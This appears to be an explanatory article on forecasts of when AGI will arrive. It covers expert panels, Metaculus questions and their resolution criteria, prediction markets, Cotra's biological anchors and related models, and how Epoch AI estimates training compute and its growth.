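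The panel had already made a similar error on programming. In November and December 2025, it forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

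The benchmark's problems change over time, so models may score lower on later sets, although the institute says it will count the result as at least 33%. A reader commenting on the institute's post also pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. The best earlier models had solved one each, three different problems in total. The difference between 14% and 33% is about three problems, so this is a weaker test of the forecasters than the percentages suggest.

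The institute nevertheless concluded that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress, and cited the tournament forecasters' errors on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY as further evidence. Individual forecasts varied widely, however, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on the hard programming problems by 2030. The institute plans to identify the panelists who do best on such questions and see what else they believe.

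New results can make a monthly survey out of date before it is published, and the Forecasting Research Institute has begun to use AI models as forecasters too. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard that combines several leading models' forecasts of catastrophes and updates them in close to real time. The dashboard does not forecast when AGI will arrive. A July 2026 analysis by the institute suggested that AI systems had matched superforecasters on a changing set of questions.

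### Why the panel expects a long wait

Part of the explanation is how the question defines AGI. A system could do most office work better than most professionals and still not qualify because it falls short in one occupation or costs too much to run. The system must also be on sale, so a restriction on its release could delay AGI under this definition even if a company had already built it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel's ninth survey, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

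Panelists explain their forecasts in writing, and on related questions the more skeptical ones give economic and practical reasons. Some consider the high valuations of AI companies and the rush to build data centers a bubble. If they are right, funding for ever larger models could run out. Others doubt that more capable AI will quickly change much in the physical world. Asked about deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, many wrote that the numbers stay high because of poverty and inadequate health systems, which new treatments would not fix.

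The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, on the tenth survey, shows this caution in its forecasts of economic growth. Even in a rapid-progress scenario, where AI can match or surpass the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by only 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades, and gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more. The ninth and tenth surveys, which ran from May 19 to July 7, 2026, focused on AI's risks and benefits and gave no new forecast of when AGI will arrive.

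The panel's experts have underestimated how fast models improve on tests, so a late date that depends on slow improvement deserves less trust. A panelist may instead give a late date because she believes that a model can excel at every test and still be years from replacing a 90th-percentile lawyer or engineer at an acceptable price. The panel's errors on MATH and LiveCodeBench Pro provide little evidence about whether she is right.

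## Metaculus and prediction markets

Metaculus is a forecasting website founded by the scientists Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin. Anyone can make a forecast there and revise it at any time, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute chooses its panelists and surveys them on a schedule. Metaculus's two main questions about AGI opened in 2020. About 1,800 people have answered one and about 1,900 the other.

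### How Metaculus combines forecasts

On a yes-or-no question, each person gives a probability, and Metaculus publishes a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. In a simplified example from Metaculus, three people answer 80%, 60% and 20%, so the median is 60%. If the person who answered 60% withdraws, the median falls to 50%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

On a question about a date, each person supplies a probability curve, and Metaculus averages the curves much as AI Impacts does. The difference is that Metaculus keeps only each person's latest forecast, ranks these from oldest (1) to newest, and weights them by rank:

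weight of forecast number n ∝ e^√n

When a question has 1,800 forecasters, the newest 100 forecasts carry about 70% of the weight. The median therefore responds quickly to news, but a few dozen people revisiting the question can also shift it. The current date reflects far fewer opinions than the number of forecasters shown on the page. Some participants are also joking. In October 2025, the "key factors" users had listed under one AGI question included an AI enrolling at an art university in Vienna, which had 22 votes.

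Forecasters mainly gain scores, medals and places on leaderboards, though some tournaments pay cash. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains why the scoring rule matters. Suppose a forecaster's score were simply the probability she gave to the actual outcome. If she believed an event had an 80% chance, answering 80% would score 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, and answering 100% would score 0.8, so she would do best by exaggerating. Metaculus uses "proper" rules, which give forecasters the highest expected score when they report what they believe. But the AGI questions give no score until they resolve, so forecasters have little reason to keep their answers up to date.

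### Eight criteria

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) sets four tests that a typical college-educated person could easily pass. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) sets four harder tests that at least some people could pass.

| Question | The system must | Current models |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Disputed |
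| Weak | Score 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge | Almost certainly pass |
| Weak | Reach the 75th percentile on SAT math from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Score high enough, but the training condition is hard to check |
| Weak | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | No accepted demonstration |
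| General | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | No accepted demonstration |
| General | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, using robotic hardware | No accepted demonstration |
| General | Score 90% on average on MMLU and at least 75% in every subject | Pass on the average, doubtful on every subject |
| General | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS programming benchmark at the first attempt | Companies rarely report this score now |

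Both questions require a single system to meet all the criteria, so a chess-style game player combined with a chatbot wouldn't qualify. The system should be able, for example, to explain its answer to an SAT problem or describe its progress while playing the game.

Models met the academic parts of the weak question early. A Winograd schema tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, as in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande, a large set of such problems, and reached the 89th percentile on SAT math. The limit of ten SAT exams in the training data is harder to satisfy. Companies train models on text from much of the web and don't publish a full list of their sources, so a model could answer every SAT question correctly and still fail the criterion.

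The Loebner Prize was an annual chatbot contest that stopped after 2019 without ever awarding its silver medal. Metaculus can replace an obsolete test with an equivalent, and its staff have said that a replacement for the Loebner test needs reasonably well-informed judges who try to expose the machine. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) calls it the hardest of the four criteria for weak AGI because it is the only adversarial one. *The Threshold of Weak AGI* (Smith, 2026), an article labeled as AI-generated, reports that the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick considers GPT-4.5 to have passed an equivalent test. The best-known evidence for that is a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, in which people took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of conversations. Those conversations lasted five minutes and the judges were not specialists, so the result falls short of the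 standard Metaculus describes. To pass, a model must also hide abilities that no human has, such as translating a poem into twelve languages in seconds.

*Montezuma's Revenge* is a 1984 game in which a player can go a long time without earning points, which makes it hard for programs that learn from rewards. Researchers at Uber beat it in 2018 with Go-Explore, but that program specialized in such games and needed far more than 100 hours of play. Companies have little commercial reason to test new language models on it.

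Models have averaged above 90% on the multiple-choice test MMLU since 2024. But researchers led by Aryo Gema found that year that 57% of the virology questions they checked contained errors, so a system that knew virology perfectly might fail to reach 75% in that subject. Assembling the Ferrari model is the only one of the eight tests that requires robotics, a field in which AI Impacts' respondents were too optimistic in 2016.

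These rules can keep a question open after the capability exists. If a company released a model in January 2027 that could meet all four weak criteria, but nobody had it play *Montezuma's Revenge* until 2029, the question would stay open for two years. It might then resolve to a date in 2029, because the rules count from the first public description of the system and its capabilities. A developer could end the wait without running every test by credibly stating that its system meets the criteria. The question's author and two AI experts can rule on disputed cases by majority vote.

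The questions could also resolve too early. *None of these indicators actually imply that the "AGI" meeting them would be dangerous or catastrophic to humanity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a developer could fine-tune one language model on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and the game. The result would be a single system, but it might be worse than before at everything else. The general question may also be too weak. Traders in Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put the chance that it is at 76%, although only seven people had traded.

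### From fifty years to four

80,000 Hours puts the median for general AI in 2020 at about fifty years away. The weak question started from a less distant date. The Decoder reported in 2023 that its median had reached January 2026, about 25 years earlier than in early 2020, which implies an original date around 2051. January 2026 passed without a resolution. These are some of the medians since early 2025:

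| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| July–August 2025 | May 2027 | July 2032 |
| October 30, 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 20, 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| July 26, 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 26, 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

In the year to July 2026, models improved quickly, but the median forecast for weakly general AI moved later by almost 16 months. Much of that shift follows from the question staying open and need not reflect growing skepticism. In July 2025, forecasters gave weakly general AI a 25% chance of arriving by late December 2025, 50% by May 2027 and 75% by May 2030. If we assume the probability was spread evenly between those dates, roughly 36% of it was on dates that had passed by July 2026. Removing that share and rescaling the rest moves the median to about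 June 2029.

The actual median in July 2026 was ten months earlier than that. Forecasters may therefore have become more optimistic about AI while their published date moved later. The calculation is rough. Some of the difference could come from people who never updated an old forecast, and some forecasters may also have read the criteria more closely. On Manifold, a trader who bet against weak AGI by the end of 2025 cited *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system rather than general doubts about AI progress.

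By October 26, Metaculus forecasters had brought their median date for weakly general AI forward by almost a year and their median date for general AI forward by about two years. A new interpretation of one criterion can't easily explain both changes. Forecasters also put a 25% chance on weakly general AI by September 23, 2026, even though that date was already a month past. Either some of them expected the question to resolve retroactively, or they hadn't updated their old forecasts.

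Forecasters may well expect AI to surpass people intellectually before anyone demonstrates that it can assemble the Ferrari, as the general question requires. This suggests that the question doesn't measure a step between weak AGI and superintelligence. The median forecast for the time between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI was 28 months. Adding that to the median date for weakly general AI, September 2027, gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the supposedly less capable general system. The comparison is rough because medians don't add exactly, and only 357 people had answered the question about superintelligence.

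The October medians predate METR's report of November 5, so they can't show whether it changed forecasts on Metaculus. The report estimated that AI development at Anthropic was already very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Lifland and colleagues moved their own dates five days after the report's release.

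### Betting on an announcement

On a prediction market, people buy and sell shares that pay a fixed amount if an event happens, so the price roughly indicates its probability. Traders can also stake more when they are more confident. *Metaculus and medians* quotes a critic who finds Metaculus hard to take seriously because its forecasters can't do this, so someone who is bluffing counts as much as an expert. The essay replies that giving each person one vote and taking the median limits the influence of people with absurd views, whereas a market would let them bet as much as they could afford.

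Manifold uses play money and lets users write their own questions, so some are loosely defined. Its market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* was to resolve "yes" if industry experts agreed that weak AGI had been reached. One user refused to bet on those terms because they considered industry experts biased.

Kalshi and Polymarket use real money and need an outcome that someone can verify, so their AGI markets depend on what a company announces. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* shows Kalshi's version, in which OpenAI is the source for the outcome. In April 2026, traders put the chance of an announcement at 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. Another company's AGI wouldn't count. The prices are only indirect evidence about OpenAI's technology, because OpenAI could announce AGI to impress investors, or build it without calling it that.

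In June 2026, Polymarket traders gave OpenAI a 12% chance of announcing before 2027 that it had achieved AGI, according to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*. They had traded only about $78,000 on the question, too little to reward much research. ClearMarket also notes that the market relies on several sources and has no rule for resolving conflicts between them.

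Interest rates are a further problem for long-range markets. Suppose that in April 2026 a trader thinks OpenAI has a 50% chance of announcing AGI before 2030, and that she could earn 4% a year elsewhere. If a winning share pays $1 at the end of 2029, she should pay at most 43 cents today for either "yes" or "no". A "no" share costs $1 minus the "yes" price, so she has no reason to trade when "yes" is between 43 and 57 cents, even if the price is seven points away from her estimate. Kalshi pays interest on open positions, which narrows this range. A trader must also consider whether money will be worth as much to her in a world with AGI, which is rarely a concern when betting on elections.

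### Accuracy on questions that have resolved

Metaculus forecasts have been more accurate overall than on AI. One analysis of its resolved yes-or-no questions on all subjects gave the community forecast a Brier score of 0.127, much better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. In 2023, after critics claimed that its AI forecasts were close to chance, Metaculus examined them and found that they clearly beat simple baselines. It also objected to treating a score of 0.207 as equivalent to a coin flip. The objection is fair, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get the same score by answering either 29% or 71% to every question, and such forecasts leave a lot of uncertainty even though they contain some information.

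The lack of real stakes doesn't seem to be the reason. Metaculus compared its forecasts with Manifold's on the same questions and found its own more accurate on average, though Manifold's traders weren't risking real money either. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) complains that disputes over resolution criteria frustrate users of both prediction markets and Metaculus. AI forecasters now rival the best humans, but Metaculus leaves bots out of its community forecast by default. Its AGI medians are therefore still human forecasts, except where people have asked an AI what to answer.

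## Forecasts calculated from computing power

Surveys, panels and prediction markets collect people's judgments about when AGI will arrive, while a forecasting model calculates a date from explicit assumptions, which readers can change one at a time. The most influential early example is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The report estimates when a developer could afford enough computation to train a transformative model, meaning a single AI model that would amount to transformative AI once many copies were running.

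The report estimates how many operations (FLOP) it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020. It then projects how many a developer will be able to buy each year as chips get cheaper, algorithms improve and companies spend more. The forecast date is the first year when a developer can buy enough to train the model.

### Six estimates of the requirement

Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible. She made six estimates of how much computation went into producing the brain and called them anchors.

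The lifetime anchor treats the computation a human brain performs while growing up as a training run. Cotra estimated that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and takes a billion seconds (32 years) to reach its most productive age, for a total of 10²⁴ FLOP. She multiplied this by 1,000, partly because AI models need far more data than children do. The evolution anchor adds up the computation performed by every nervous system since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each about as simple as a nematode worm and performing 10⁴ FLOP per second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, this comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

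Three neural network anchors assume a model that does about ten times as much computation as a brain and has the same ratio of parameters to computation as existing networks. The amount of training data depends on the "effective horizon", which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has helped. This is almost immediate for predicting the next word, while learning to master new skills over months might need months of experience for each data point. Cotra called the effective horizon her biggest uncertainty and treated short, medium and long horizons as separate anchors. It differs from METR's time horizon, which describes finished models.

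The genome anchor also uses a long horizon, but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million.

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (seconds to minutes) | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (minutes to days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (up to 32 years) | 10³⁸ | 15% |
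| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's own judgments. She also ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP, roughly what DeepMind had used to train its StarCraft-playing program AlphaStar, and lowered the probability of those up to 10²⁷. She argued that if so little computation were enough, some company would already have built a transformative model or at least made a lot of money trying. This adjustment raised the lifetime anchor's median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

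### From FLOP to a date

The medium-horizon anchor, which has the largest weight, shows how the calculation works. For the neural network anchors, Cotra used this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the model's computation per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much information as a person does in a second. H is the effective horizon in subjective seconds, P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of data points the model needs. With F = 10¹⁶, H = 32,000 (nearly nine hours), P = 3 × 10¹⁴, K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, the formula gives about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Cotra used a range of values for each input, and her median was lower, at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. At the 2020 price of about 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the median amount would have cost $300 quadrillion, thousands of times the world's annual output.

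*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) lists the assumptions that make the training affordable. Cotra expected a $1 billion training run in 2025, after which spending would double about every two years until it neared 1% of the largest country's GDP. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. Better algorithms would halve the amount of computation required every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. The table below assumes that they halve it every three years and that the US economy grows by 3% a year from $21 trillion in 2020. Its last column shows effective compute, the product of the other three columns, measured in FLOP at 2020 efficiency.

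| Year | Spending on the largest run | FLOP per dollar | Gain from algorithms since 2020 | Effective FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 3-fold | 10²⁷ |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 32-fold | 7 × 10³⁰ |
| 2040 | $180 billion | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 100-fold | 5 × 10³² |
| 2047 | $470 billion | 2 × 10²⁰ | 510-fold | 4 × 10³⁴ |

On these assumptions, a developer can first afford the model in 2047. The table leaves out Cotra's limit on total gains from algorithms, and including it could make the date later.

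Combining all the anchors gave an 8% chance that the computation would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, according to Epoch AI's guide to the report. The exact median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that her aggressive assumptions gave 2040 and her conservative ones 2090.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median for transformative AI to 2040 and gave it a 15% chance of arriving by 2030. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, become more confident that training on short horizons could be enough, and seen AI improve faster than she expected. That update came out before ChatGPT, so 2040 is a poor guide to what she thinks now. In January 2026 she gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research and development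 by the end of the year, and a 5% chance of AI that outperforms top human experts. By March she was working at METR and wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published on Planned Obsolescence, that her January forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

### Which errors mattered

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares Cotra's growth rates with Epoch AI's later measurements, using a report card that John Crox published in 2025. Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale. She expected them to become 1.3 times as efficient each year, and Epoch AI measured 3 times. The rest of the error came from growth in computation itself, which works out to about 2.8-fold a year in her forecast and 3.6-fold in reality.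 Cotra was close on spending and on how fast prices fell, but she did not account for companies training their models for longer.

In the medium-horizon example, the inputs multiply to growth of only about 2.4-fold a year after 2025, lower than the 3.6-fold in the comparison. If algorithms instead improve 3-fold a year from 2025, with no limit on the total gain, the date moves from 2047 to 2035. Using Epoch AI's full 10.7-fold rate brings it forward only two more years, to 2033, so the assumption about algorithms accounts for 12 of the 14 years. Neither 2035 nor 2033 is a forecast, because spending and efficiency may not keep growing so fast.

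Cotra said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, which meant that the requirement had halved about every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed slower progress because researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined task than on general ability. Later research found that the measured speed varies about tenfold between tasks. It also found that progress is faster on hard tasks, which leave more room for improvement, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task.

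She also started from too high a price for computing. In 2022 she raised her estimate for 2025 to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, almost ten times the figure in the table. Newer chips were two to three times as powerful as the one in her original estimate, large companies paid less than the rental price, and developers used more of each chip's capacity. This correction alone would make the date in the example about four years earlier.

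Professional forecasters did worse than Cotra on some of the same inputs. The median superforecaster in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament predicted that the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million, but Epoch AI estimated that a developer had already spent more by 2023. The tournament's forecasts of algorithmic progress were better than Cotra's, with a predicted halving time of 1.6 years, but they covered only image classification.

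### The anchors and their critics

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole method. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) explains that he thought the brain's computation was a poor guide to how much a machine would need. He also expected a new approach to make AI much easier to build, as had happened when researchers moved on from hand-written logical rules. He reasoned that if current methods would take until the 2050s, people would probably find better ones sooner. He was right that 2050 was too late, but his main reason has not held up so far. By February 2026, Astral Codex Ten judged that no such new approach had appeared and that progress had mostly been smooth and measurable, as Cotra assumed.

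Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky accepted many of the criticisms, but replied in the Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method is useful for setting limits on the date. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so a deliberate search with as much computation should probably succeed too. Cotra gave this a 90% chance. She pointed out that, on her estimates, AlphaStar's entire training run used less computation than one second of evolution, yet AlphaStar could do far more than the earliest animals with neurons.

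*Biological anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* disputes that limit. A search succeeds only if the set of designs includes one that works and the search can find it efficiently, and nobody knows how to specify such a set for AGI. Lin also doubts that scaling up the architectures of 2022 would be enough to reach AGI. These objections are strongest against the evolution anchor, and they show that a developer could afford the computation without knowing how to use it to build AGI.

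Another complaint is that a range from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP is too wide to be informative. Its width in years depends on how fast effective compute grows. At about 1.7-fold a year, the rate in the last years of the worked example, crossing those 13 factors of ten would take more than half a century, while at 10.7-fold a year it would take about 13 years. Astral Codex Ten adds that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the brain-based anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the median. The post does not settle whether that was good design or luck.

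If the choice of anchor matters so little, the forecast depends heavily on the growth rates. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist warned early on that the elaborate model might depend on one or two of them. He was most concerned about the assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper, and mentioned algorithms only briefly. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, objected that Cotra gave some of these rates as single values instead of ranges. This made the model overconfident, and it assigned less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

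People may also disagree with the result a model calculates from their own estimates. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' figures into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved to about 2090, and the chance of it arriving by 2070 was about 35%. When asked directly, the median superforecaster gave only a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070 and a 13% chance of AGI. The question defined transformative AI as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%.

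### Four related models

In his work on "semi-informative priors", Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance of AGI from little more than how long people had been trying to build it. He treated AI research as a series of failed attempts and adapted a rule by Pierre-Simon Laplace. If p is the chance of success on the first attempt and n attempts have failed, the chance of success within the next m attempts is m ÷ (n + m + 1/p − 1). Counting each year from 1957 to 2020 as one failure, Laplace's original p of 1/2 gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, while a p of 1/300 gives 4%. Davidson also tried counting researchers' work and computation as attempts, which raises the chance when either grows quickly. His overall estimate was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. The method ignores how close current systems seem to be to AGI, so it works better as a starting point than as a final forecast.

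Davidson's 2023 takeoff model kept Cotra's focus on effective compute but accounted for AI speeding up its own development. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of the tasks in the economy and in research. This increases output and improves chips and algorithms, which raises effective compute further. The model estimates when AI would go from doing 20% of cognitive tasks to doing all of them, and how quickly. According to Astral Codex Ten, this feedback moved the median for AGI from 2053 to 2043, and Crox's version with Epoch AI's measured growth rates gives 2030. The AI Futures Project later built its own model of AI-accelerated research.

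Epoch AI's Direct Approach, also from 2023, uses scaling laws instead of comparisons with the brain. These formulas predict how well a language model will guess the next word from the computation used to train it. The better it guesses, the more text a judge must read to tell its writing from a person's. Epoch AI estimated how much training a model would need to pass as human over the length of a scientific paper, for example, reasoning that such a model could do the scientist's work. The estimate is meant as an upper limit on the training needed, since an AI could be useful without imitating people perfectly. However, small errors in predicting words could still include the mistakes that ruin a proof. *Timelines to Transformative AI* points out that the Direct Approach and biological anchors both assume that greater scale will be enough.

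GATE, an economic model that Epoch AI released in 2025, simulates the path to full automation. In the model, investment in chips and research increases effective compute, which lets AI automate more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. GATE calculates how much a society that wanted to maximize its long-run welfare would invest at each stage, which may be far more than real companies would risk. Users must enter an estimate of the effective compute needed for full automation, the quantity that Cotra's anchors and the Direct Approach try to estimate.

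### Epoch AI's review of published timelines

Epoch AI reviewed published timelines, including Metaculus forecasts from October 2022 and older models, and divided them into those based on explicit models and those based on judgment. Eight staff members rated how much they trusted each source, and Epoch AI weighted the sources by these ratings. The weighted average of the models had a median of 2089, compared with 2045 for the judgments.

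| Source | Type | Median | Weight within its type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Model | 2052 | 50% |
| Semi-informative priors | Model | After 2100 | 28% |
| Past changes in the rate of economic growth | Model | After 2100 | 16% |
| Rate of important AI discoveries | Model | After 3000 | 3% |
| Whole brain emulation | Model | 2064 | 3% |
| Samotsvety, a team of top forecasters | Judgment | 2043 | 40% |
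| Metaculus | Judgment | 2039 | 23% |
| Cotra's personal forecast | Judgment | 2040 | 17% |
| Karnofsky's personal forecast | Judgment | 2060 | 12% |
| AI Impacts survey | Judgment | 2059 | 8% |

The staff compared models only with other models, so their ratings do not show that they trusted models less than judgments. But the review gives reasons to rely less on the models' average. It describes models as a way to form a starting estimate, and judgments as what people believe after considering everything they know, including the models. Several models also used only long-run historical patterns and gave a large chance that AI would arrive centuries from now, which makes their average forecast much later.

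That average depends heavily on the weights. The models' combined chance of transformative AI by 2100 is about 33% with one staff member's ratings and about 68% with another's. The median date would be after 2100 in the first case and well before 2100 in the second.

The judgments agreed much more closely, but they were not independent. Cotra's forecast came from an updated version of her own model, and Karnofsky had drawn on several of the models in the review. The sources also defined the event differently. Samotsvety's forecasters, for example, predicted when an AI could pass a demanding Turing test.

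## Epoch AI's records of computing power, efficiency and spending

Cotra had to guess how fast computing power and algorithms would improve. Epoch AI, an independent nonprofit that relies mainly on donations, measured both and found faster growth than she had assumed. Its largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, where Cotra wrote her report. According to Epoch AI's *Our funding*, Coefficient Giving has granted it about $48 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026.

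Epoch AI also works for companies whose models it tracks. It has tested models for Google DeepMind and xAI and developed the FrontierMath benchmark for OpenAI. It also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. Epoch AI admits in *What is Epoch* that it made a mistake in how it disclosed OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath. These ties are a bigger concern for benchmark results than for estimates of computing power, because outsiders can redo those estimates using Epoch AI's published data and its notes on each one.

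Epoch AI's *AI Models* database covers more than 3,500 models from 1950 onward. Epoch AI aims to include most models that were the best of their time, had a million monthly users or gathered more than 1,000 academic citations. Other databases, shown in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, cover chip sales, chip ownership, AI companies' finances and large data centers. Epoch AI tracks the data centers through satellite images and permits. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) added estimates of how much computing power five leading developers use.

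### Estimating the compute behind a model

If a company publishes a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, Epoch AI estimates the computation used in training with a rule of thumb: six FLOP per parameter per token. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying these gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure in Epoch AI's records. Using V3's total of 671 billion parameters instead would make the estimate about 18 times too high, because most of them are inactive for any given token.

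Many companies publish neither number. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives a second method, which starts from the hardware:

training FLOP = number of chips × seconds of training × peak FLOP per second × utilization

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that it actually reaches. In large training runs it is usually 30–50%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

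xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, shows how much guesswork this can involve. Epoch AI started from what was known about the training of Grok 3, made assumptions about how far xAI had scaled it up, and arrived at 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at a precision commonly used for training. At 40% utilization, the calculation is:

246 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

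The estimate would be 2.7 × 10²⁶ at 30% utilization and 4.4 × 10²⁶ at 50%. Epoch AI lists 5 × 10²⁶, slightly above this range. This would make sense if xAI did some of the training at a lower precision, where the chips are faster. The number of chip-hours is much less certain than the utilization, because it is based on vague public statements by xAI.

Epoch AI labels each entry by its accuracy. "Confident" means there is a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of 3 of the estimate, "likely" means within a factor of 10, and "speculative" means within a factor of about 30. The label describes the least certain of an entry's main figures. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the labels have had this statistical meaning only since June 2024.

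Epoch AI classes its estimate of Grok 4's training compute as "speculative", so the range runs from about 1.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The top of that range is hard to believe. At about $2 per chip-hour, the estimate itself implies a cost of $490 million, while the top of the range is thirty times as much computation and would have cost nearly $15 billion.

Epoch AI bases some estimates on even less information. It estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP to train, based on comments from Anthropic suggesting that the training cost a few tens of millions of dollars. When Epoch AI knows almost nothing about how a model was trained, it can estimate the compute from the model's benchmark scores. Researchers then have to exclude that model from any study of how compute affects scores, since the reasoning would be circular.

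### Growth in compute, chips and power

These are Epoch AI's main growth rates, mostly from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard it updated on November 5:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5-fold | Since 2020 |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | Since 2024 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold | Since 2023 |
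| Power needed to train the largest models | More than 2-fold | Estimate from August 2025 |

For the first figure, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4- to 6-fold a year, which over three years means growth of between 64-fold and 216-fold. *Training compute of frontier AI models* cites Epoch AI's 2022 estimate of about 4-fold a year. That estimate covered notable models of all kinds since 2010, so the change from 4 to 5 is not evidence that growth has sped up.

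Training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying this by the gain in chip performance per dollar gives about 5.2, close to the growth in training compute, although the periods differ. Companies have therefore achieved most of the growth by spending more. Chip performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about 6-fold in 2023, when ChatGPT set off a rush to buy them. It now grows 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as training compute has grown since 2020. The largest training runs can't outpace the supply of chips by that much forever.

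### Prices and the lag of open-weight models

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen much faster than the price of chips. Epoch AI estimates that it has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task and the level of performance. Better chips explain only a small part of this. Companies have also learned to get the same performance from smaller models and to run models more efficiently, and competition may have cut their profit margins.

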